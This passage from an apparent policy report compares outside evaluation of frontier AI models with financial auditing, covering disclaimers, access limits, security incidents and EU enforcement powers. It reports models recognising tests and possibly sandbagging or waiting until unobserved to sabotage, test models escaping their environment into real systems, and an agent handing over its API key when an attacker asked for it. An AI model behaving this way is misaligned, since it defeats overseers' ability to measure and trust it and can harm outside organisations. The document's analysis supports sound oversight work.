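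Gyges's objection about staffing is partly about money. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can probably grow. The number of staff needed also depends on the task. Two and a half people were enough to compare two versions of a report and analyse a year of benchmark scores, but they could not have monitored what thousands of employees and their AI agents did every day, which is closer to what a bank supervisor's office does.

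The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also describes its role more modestly than Amodei's comparison with banking suggests. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

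## What can an evaluator do when access is too thin to judge?

A developer can release a model without an outsider's sign-off, unlike a listed company publishing its accounts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, says its member firms arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate". An evaluator can still withhold its conclusion, so that the developer cannot cite it as reassurance.

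Auditors also have clients who won't show them everything, and the profession has detailed rules about what to write when that happens.

### How auditors report what they could not check

Auditors call it a "scope limitation" when they cannot get enough evidence. The *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, which auditors in many countries outside the United States follow, lists three causes: circumstances outside the company's control, such as records that no longer exist; timing, such as the company appointing the auditor too late to watch it count its stock; and limits imposed by management, such as keeping the auditor away from the count. If the auditor can get adequate evidence some other way, there is no scope limitation.

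What the auditor writes depends on how much of the accounts the problem could affect:

| | Effects material but confined | Effects material and pervasive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor has enough evidence and finds the accounts wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for" the possible effects of a stated matter, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, could cover a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern something fundamental to a reader's understanding of them.

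If management imposes a limit after the auditor has taken the job, the auditor must first ask for its removal. If management refuses, the auditor tells the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If those fail and the effects on the financial statements could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets a blunter rule in *AS 3105*, under which auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly restricts their work.

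Both standards also regulate the wording, so that a disclaimer doesn't read like faint approval. Auditors may not soften a qualified opinion with "subject to". When they disclaim, they may not approve individual items in the same accounts. The PCAOB bars them from listing the procedures they completed, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. Auditors must still report any problems they found, and they may not disclaim to avoid saying that the accounts are wrong.

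### Why companies fear a disclaimer

A listed American company must file audited accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept a disclaimer in place of an opinion. A company that receives a disclaimer may therefore miss its filing deadline, breach its loan agreements and, if the problem lasts, lose its stock exchange listing. Managers who know this will usually let the auditor watch the inventory count, so the disclaimer is valuable mostly because the prospect of one persuades companies to grant access.

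A developer faces no such consequences if an evaluator declines to reach a conclusion. It can release the model on the planned day and rely on its own tests. It may get some bad publicity, and a cautious customer might ask questions, but neither is as serious as losing a listing.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research came closest to an auditor's disclaimer in early 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. In preliminary tests, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

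Apollo and Anthropic wrote the published statement together, and they end it by warning that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

Anthropic was already correcting the published system card by 6 February, so Apollo had less than two weeks between its first access and the release. An auditor would distinguish two sources of the limitation. The model's evaluation awareness, which Anthropic hadn't imposed, made Apollo's existing tests uninformative. But Anthropic chose the release date, which left no time to build better tests. The statement doesn't mention whether Apollo asked for more time.

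Anthropic approached the problem differently, by suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated and then repeating some of its behavioural audits. This requires white-box access, and nothing in the statement suggests that Apollo had any.

UK AISI tested the same model for three working days and did report findings, which Anthropic printed just before Apollo's statement. It found no sabotage of safety research on its tasks. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet when UK AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for those two models and 50% for guessing. UK AISI warned that the model might behave differently in real use, might sabotage research extremely rarely, or might wait until it was confident of not getting caught.

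Apollo often saw the model say it suspected a test, while UK AISI rarely did, probably because they used different scenarios. Anthropic and UK AISI both found that the model was good at recognising tests but did not consistently say so. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* predicts that later Opus models will recognise tests better and mention it less. If that happens, an evaluator who relies on the model to voice its suspicions would see fewer warnings as the problem got worse.

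Evaluation awareness could affect every result in UK AISI's test, and an auditor with a doubt that broad would have to decline to give an opinion. UK AISI avoided this problem by claiming only that it saw no sabotage on its own tasks, which stays true even if the model was pretending. Readers may mistake this for a broader claim about the model's behavior. Anthropic wrote that UK AISI's findings largely corroborated its own analysis.

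Apollo's statement would also break the PCAOB's rule against listing completed work, since it mentions that preliminary tests found nothing egregious. But the rule would be too strict for AI if it covered every finding, because the high evaluation awareness that Apollo found is useful to anyone else planning to test the model. A sensible version would require AI evaluators who disclaim an opinion to publish every problem they found and leave out the clean results, which is roughly what auditors already do.

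There is no sign that Apollo's decision affected the release. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer chose the safety standard for the model, using third-party assessments as one of several inputs. Anthropic's account of that process doesn't mention that one of the assessments had ended without a result. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic treated the lack of a result as a minor procedural detail when it should have treated it as a serious warning.

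The complaint is fair about the consequences but a little harsh about Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic gave Apollo's statement its own numbered section and let Apollo help write it. A less candid developer could have left Apollo out, and few people would have known.

### METR's clarification about GPT-4 and Claude

In METR's early work, the evaluator left it to the developer to explain the limits of its testing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stated clearly in the system card that METR's forerunner had been unable to fine-tune the model and had not tested the final version. It added that a reliable judgement of the model's risky capabilities would require doing both.

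People still came to think of METR as an auditor. In its 2024 clarification, METR called the work on GPT-4 and Claude informal pilots or research collaborations. It had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform a release decision.

The PCAOB does not let a company explain the limits of an audit in a note to its own accounts, because describing the scope is the auditor's job. If METR had been free to publish its own description alongside GPT-4, there might have been less confusion to clear up a year later. Apollo's co-written statement was an improvement, since it appeared with the system card.

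By 2025, METR was stating the limits of its evaluations in its own reports. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, quotes METR's caveat that its set-up for o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR presented this as a qualification to a result, but sandbagging, like evaluation awareness, could affect every score, so an auditor might have declined to give an opinion.

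### What an evaluator could be negligent about

An evaluator might clear a model that later helps someone cause a disaster. If the victims sued the evaluator for negligence, they would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their harm.

The duty is uncertain. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue a company's accountants for negligence, partly because anyone might have relied on the accounts. But that case concerned financial loss, and courts are generally more willing to find a duty when carelessness causes physical injury.

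For the second element, American courts sometimes use a test from Judge Learned Hand. It is careless to skip a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. An evaluator with thin access could be accused of three different failures, and the test treats them very differently.

An evaluator can take no precaution against missing a danger that its access could not reveal. In the effort model, no penalty raises detection above the ceiling that access sets, so liability would only punish the evaluator for taking part. The evaluator should still be responsible for how it uses the access it has. If a developer provides the model's chain of thought and the evaluator never reads it, the missed danger may well be the evaluator's fault.

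**Failing to state the limit.** It takes almost no effort to write a paragraph stating how many days of access the evaluator had and which versions and interfaces it tested, so B is tiny and the case for liability is at its strongest. Omitting this can do real damage, because an authority that overestimates a test's sensitivity, as in the earlier example, may permit a release that it would have refused if it had an accurate description of the test.

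Causation would still be hard to prove because, under current arrangements, it is often likely that the developer would have released the model even with the missing paragraph included. The evaluator can also describe its access, but it can rarely express its sensitivity as a percentage.

A non-disclosure agreement like METR's in 2023 makes the problem worse, because the evaluator may have promised not to describe the limits on its access. An evaluator that makes such a promise is careless in signing the agreement.

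**Accepting the engagement.** It may seem irresponsible to take on a test that can't support a conclusion. But even a poor test catches some dangerous models, and refusing gives up those catches. Suppose that the developer fixes every dangerous model the test flags, and that a clean report makes people less careful, so that each dangerous model it misses does a fraction f more harm than it otherwise would. With sensitivity s, the test reduces total harm only if

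(1 − s)(1 + f) < 1, which means f < s / (1 − s).

At a sensitivity of 20%, the limit on f is 25%, so the test does more harm than good if false comfort adds more than a quarter to the harm from the models it misses. At 90%, the limit is 900%, so the test is worth running even if people badly over-trust it.

On this reasoning, an evaluator can responsibly accept thin access if it is free to publish the limits and has some reason to think readers will notice them. INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited time, computing power or access to first establish whether the result matters to a decision, according to UK AISI's summary of its guidance. If the only likely use of a test is a reassuring line in a press release, the evaluator should probably decline.

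Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection doesn't leave a gap in liability. A natural condition would be that evaluators state the limits on their access, so that only those who do are protected from liability for what they couldn't see.

### Whether disclaimers protect the public

The argument for disclaimers follows from the same inequality. Evaluators with thin access can't change s much, but a prominent disclaimer can lower f by discouraging people from relying on a weak result. Under the international auditing standard, auditors must explain a disclaimer because the explanation may guard against inappropriate reliance on the accounts. A disclaimer also shows governments and other evaluators which questions remain open.

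The counterargument is that disclaimers may become routine. If every evaluator attaches the same paragraph about limited time and access to every report, it won't help readers tell a three-day test from a three-month one. It would also give evaluators an excuse for lazy work, because an evaluator that has already said it could not rule anything out has less to lose from a careless test.

Disclaimers also put very little pressure on developers, as the release of Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates. Companies open their records to auditors because a disclaimer would be expensive. When an evaluator's disclaimer is only a paragraph deep in a system card, the developer has little reason to offer another month of testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies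 than people. A developer gets some of that protection if it can announce that it invited outside testers, whatever they concluded.

Both arguments seem right. A disclaimer can correct what readers believe about a test without improving the test itself, and it will put pressure on the developer only if someone with power over the release treats it as a reason to wait.

If customers or officials punished developers for every disclosed disclaimer while publication remained voluntary, developers would have a reason to keep disclaimers out of their system cards or to choose evaluators who never write them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select. Developers could partly remedy this by disclosing every external engagement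 when it begins. An engagement that ended without a result would then be visible even if nobody published a statement about it.

### Standards for reporting limited access

Evaluation reports have often left out the information a reader needs to judge the evaluator's access. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that reports tended to give too little detail about the resources behind an evaluation and the integrity of the process, among other things. Several groups have since proposed standards.

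The most detailed is STREAM, a checklist for developers' model reports that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up after consulting 23 experts. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Several of its questions bear on access, including whether the report specifies:

- the exact version of the model tested
- which safeguards were active during testing
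- how the testers elicited the model's abilities
- how long they had to interpret the results before deployment
- any notable disagreements about what the results meant

Some details would help people who want to build weapons. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving those details to an independent third party and printing a statement from that party in the report.

A report that followed STREAM would let readers tell a three-day test of an early checkpoint from a long test of the final model. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. The checklist also has no item for access that an evaluator requested but didn't get. Those unmet requests may be the most useful thing for a gatekeeper to know about, because they distinguish limits the developer imposed from limits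 nobody could have avoided.

According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), OpenAI's 2026 playbook for third-party assessments similarly requires assessors to disclose the system they tested, its tools and scaffold, their elicitation methods and their validity checks. *Benchmark Contamination* also recommends stating which conclusions a score does not support. For example, if evaluators report that a model's score was still rising at the largest budget tested, readers can see that the score is a lower bound, not a ceiling. Such a specific caveat is much harder to copy from one report to the next than a general warning about limited access.

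Brundage and colleagues propose replacing some of the prose in audit reports with a grade, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A grade would be harder to overlook than a caveat, though a developer could still decide which grade of audit to permit.

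For evaluators who work inside a company, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that reports summarise the terms of engagement and explain how those terms constrained access, independence and the reporting of findings. It also recommends publishing detailed reports at least every quarter and securing guarantees that developers cannot block findings. It cites METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's monitoring as a precedent because the resulting report described the limits on access and the significance of its redactions.

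The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, made similar demands in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in September 2026. The letter calls for evaluators to be transparent about the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation, and for developers to help them do so. The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations.

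Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. An evaluator who wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to play down how thin its access was, or to give a qualified conclusion when it should have declined to reach any. Rules about what a report must contain can limit that temptation, but the developer still decides who gets invited back.

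## Why do developers limit access, and who could require more?

Some of the reasons developers give for restricting outside testing are good. The most serious is the risk that someone steals the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model, train away its refusals and keep using it after the developer withdraws it, and the developer can't get the copy back.

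Evaluators rarely need a model's weights, but lesser access also carries risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks, drawing on 39 experts convened by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with Google's support. The risks include theft, tampering with the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test ends.

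Trade secrets can leak through an interface that looks harmless. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used simple linear algebra to work out details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities. Just before it chooses a word, a model holds a list of d numbers, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of the V words in its vocabulary. An evaluator can collect the scores for n prompts in a table with n rows and V columns. The table's rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others, and it can never exceed d. As the evaluator adds prompts, the rank rises until it reaches d, which is the width of the model. (Log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant in each row, which barely affects the result.) A competitor would like to know d, but would need far more information to reproduce the model.

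People can leak secrets as well. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and someone who has studied a developer's filters would know how to get past them in the public version.

### Two near misses at METR

In August 2026, METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems earlier that year.

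In March, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server protected by a Google login. A bug in the app, much of which AI had written, silently disabled the login for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent's API key (the password that lets a program use a model) by asking the agent for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of tokens on public models. METR was slow to notice partly because the developer had supplied the tokens free, so there was no bill or spending limit, and partly because METR was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages from its own large tests.

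In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach frontier models. The hackers used agents to search for weaknesses and tried to phish staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made one of its databases reachable through a public website. The database should have held only results from public models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. The hackers made a passing attempt to get in this way but didn't find the bug that would have given them access. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

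METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, and an outside security firm checked its findings about the first. Developers can still fairly cite the May attack, because a single bug kept professional criminals from reaching material that METR had promised to protect. But neither incident involved weights or the deeper access that developers usually refuse, such as fine-tuning and activations. The stolen key worked only on models that anyone could pay to use. The incidents are a good reason to inspect an evaluator's security before granting access, but a weaker reason to give a secure evaluator a more limited interface.

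In the most serious known accidents from outside testing, the models themselves got out of the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards for testing, and a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic says that, unlike helpful-only versions, they still had their safety training and lacked only the usual filters and monitoring. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and four days later notified its evaluation partner Irregular and the three affected organisations.

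A developer could reasonably conclude from this that it should inspect a test environment before letting a helpful-only model into it. Keeping all such tests in-house would be harder to justify, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that same month during OpenAI's own testing.

### Staff time and scarce evaluators

Outside testing also takes up staff time, because someone at the developer has to set up accounts, answer questions and repair the interface. Charnock and colleagues note that the people who can do this securely may not have the time. They suggest appointing one liaison for each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate from scratch. Neither suggestion helps much if the developer doesn't want to delay a release.

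Even a willing developer may struggle to find evaluators. A team that spends 20 business days on each model can test about 12 models a year. If five developers each released five significant models a year, testing them for a single type of risk would need two full-time teams. Two teams isn't many, but few people have the skills. The government-funded UK AISI assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. Uuk (2026) argues in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that qualified people are so scarce that the EU should accept evaluators straight from AI companies until August 2028, and apply stricter rules about past employment only after that.

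Developers also have less admirable reasons to limit access. A bad finding is embarrassing, and as the earlier example of a strategic developer showed, a company benefits from a test that misses problems if it cares only about releasing its model. Outsiders can't see a developer's reasons, but they can learn something about them from the kinds of access it refuses. A developer worried about theft should be fairly comfortable letting evaluators study activations on a locked-down computer in its own office. If it refuses that too, it is probably more worried about staff time or what the evaluators would find.

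### Opening a model without handing it over

Researchers use the term "structured access" for interfaces that expose parts of a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator who wanted to train a probe would send a batch of prompts and name a layer. The server would run the prompts and return the activations at that layer. For fine-tuning, the evaluator would upload training examples, the server would train a private copy of the model on them, and the evaluator would query that copy until the developer deleted it. The developer can cap how much data the server returns and close the account when the test ends. Ordinary query access already works this way. As of the start of 2026, nobody appears to have tried the version with activations on closed frontier models.

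Evaluators can also work at the developer's office, as METR did at Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues list controls that other industries use for such visits, including document review rooms, escorts, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI model summarise material that no outsider may read, though the auditors would have to trust the summary.

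Much useful access involves no contact with the model, and developers already grant it. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, which gave readers an outside opinion on what the company had removed.

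Secure enclaves, the sealed areas of a chip described earlier, would protect both sides' secrets at once:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only certain results.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave, calculates its hash, and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware.
3. Both sides check the signature. The developer then sends its encrypted weights and the evaluator its encrypted questions, which only the enclave can unlock.
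4. The program runs the tests and releases the agreed results.

With an enclave, the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train its next model on them. But an evaluator who receives only scores cannot read the transcripts, and METR catches cheating by reading transcripts. The developer and the evaluator would have to agree in advance on how much of each transcript to release. Enclaves are also further from routine use than the other methods.

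Evaluators can reduce leaks on their own side by sorting information into tiers. METR has six confidentiality levels. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers testing that model can see its outputs. Its rules even cover calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays. Staff should also avoid confirming that METR *lacks* access to a model, because that narrows down which ones it has. METR had these measures in place by February 2026, before either incident, but sensitive outputs still ended up in a database meant for a lower tier in May.

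None of this removes the risk, but developers already accept a similar risk from their own staff. Suppose 500 employees can use a helpful-only model and the developer gives five evaluators access too. If each evaluator is as likely to leak it as an employee, the total risk rises by 1%. If each is ten times as likely, it rises by 10%. These numbers are invented, and the increase would be much larger for a developer with only 20 employees cleared for its most secret work. For most kinds of access, though, Charnock and colleagues seem right that existing safeguards can probably keep the extra risk manageable.

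### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out what evaluators should get. Under Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, evaluation teams receive "adequate access to the model". This includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, output probabilities, chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. As an example of enough time, the appendix gives "at least 20 business days" for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Teams should also have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering support to fix bugs that lower a model's score.

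Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to external evaluators and requires developers to use such evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer may skip external testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks were already judged acceptable. It may also skip the testing if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

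The Code would improve on most of the testing windows in the earlier table, but it leaves the developer a lot of discretion. The 20 days are only an example, and the developer makes the initial judgement of what is "adequate", taking into account the security risks of deeper access. The "similarly safe" exception depends partly on light benchmarks, which the developer can run itself. The new model must score no higher than the old one, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no material risk. A model that makes a real advance at the frontier ought to fail that test, but it might pass if its capabilities are poorly elicited, since scores can depend heavily on the set-up, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

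The Code is firm that developers may not store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. METR had no such promise from OpenAI for the second version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it received.

Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the main benefit of signing is a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way.

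### The Commission's power to demand a model

The AI Act itself gives the European Commission much stronger powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model when the information a developer has supplied isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Office can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, so a private evaluator could one day test a model with the Commission's authority.

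The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what that access can include. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state as it runs, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging of the test. It can also set minimum speeds, which would prevent a low rate limit from ruining an evaluation that needs billions of tokens.

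Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these powers in the draft but criticized it for leaving the length of an evaluation entirely to the Commission and not mentioning helpful-only versions, which lack safeguards. The final text still sets no minimum length and doesn't name helpful-only versions, though employee-level access would presumably cover them wherever employees use them. It does now require outside experts to declare their interests, which Uuk had found missing from the draft.

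*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases that risk serious damage, the European Commission can also keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it faced what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called its first enforcement test. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety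 incidents. By 6 December the Commission was assessing their replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month into AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms.

The EU AI Office's visible enforcement has so far consisted of questions to developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that a developer can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can demand access to the model.

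Article 92 is still a poor substitute for routine testing before release. The Office chooses when to use it, and developers can launch models without waiting for an evaluation. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

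Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly define what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when testing can stop, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would let the EU AI Office observe developers more closely, though the teams would still need a standard to judge by.

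### State laws and voluntary promises

American state laws require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a developer with annual sales of $20 billion would be $600 million.

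New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, largely follows California's approach and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law gives an evaluator the right to test anything, but both could discourage a developer from quietly dropping its evaluators, because customers and journalists could see the change.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard has a stricter access requirement but no legal force. Under the standard, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Matching access to the test is sensible, because testing whether a model refuses to give bomb recipes requires much less access than testing for sandbagging. But neither the standard nor the EU's Code specifies what access each kind of test needs.

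In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the call promises outside testing "where appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum uses the same qualification. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators promises much more access, similar to an employee's, but the company can still decline individual requests or end the arrangement.

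| Source of access | Who decides what is adequate | If the developer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer at first, then the AI Office | It may have to prove compliance with the AI Act another way |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | A fine, and in urgent cases possibly a block on the model |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer | Nothing, if its disclosures are accurate |
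| AEF-1 | Evaluator and developer, by agreement | The evaluator can decline the work |
| Paris Call | Each signatory | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's commitment | Anthropic | Bad publicity |

### An auditor's right to ask

British company law lets auditors decide what information they need. Under section 499 of the Companies Act 2006, a company's auditor has a right of access "at all times" to its books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also require any officer or employee to provide whatever information and explanations the auditor "thinks necessary" for the job. Failing to answer promptly is an offence unless a prompt answer wasn't reasonably practicable. Knowingly or recklessly giving the auditor a materially false answer can lead to two years in prison. An auditor who doesn't get the necessary information must say so in the audit report.

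The right to explanations would transfer to AI quite easily. METR took OpenAI's most critical answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on trust. If a false answer were a crime for the employee who gave it, METR would have had better reason to believe those answers. Such a rule would put no model weights at risk and take little extra staff time, but it would catch only lies and recklessness, not honest mistakes like the omission of a dataset from Claude Opus 4's training.

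The auditor's right to records is harder to adapt to AI evaluation. British law requires companies to keep adequate accounting records, so an auditor usually has records to inspect. An evaluator has to run experiments instead, which require the developer's hardware, help from its engineers and weeks of work. A statute modelled on section 499 would have to grant use of the model as well as access to records about it, and a court would find it harder to decide how much use is reasonable.

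AI evaluators also handle more dangerous material than financial auditors do. Misusing a ledger can cause serious financial harm, but a helpful-only model might help someone make a pathogen. Parliament could give auditors such broad rights partly because they belong to a regulated profession, with qualifications, supervision and duties of confidentiality. AI evaluators have nothing equivalent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and a body like the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. Lawmakers would probably need something like this before they could safely let evaluators decide what access they need.

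Even with these rights, a British auditor depends on the client for its appointment and fee, and shareholders can vote to remove it. But the next auditor would have the same rights under section 499, so the company, unlike an AI developer, cannot get a less intrusive audit by changing firms.
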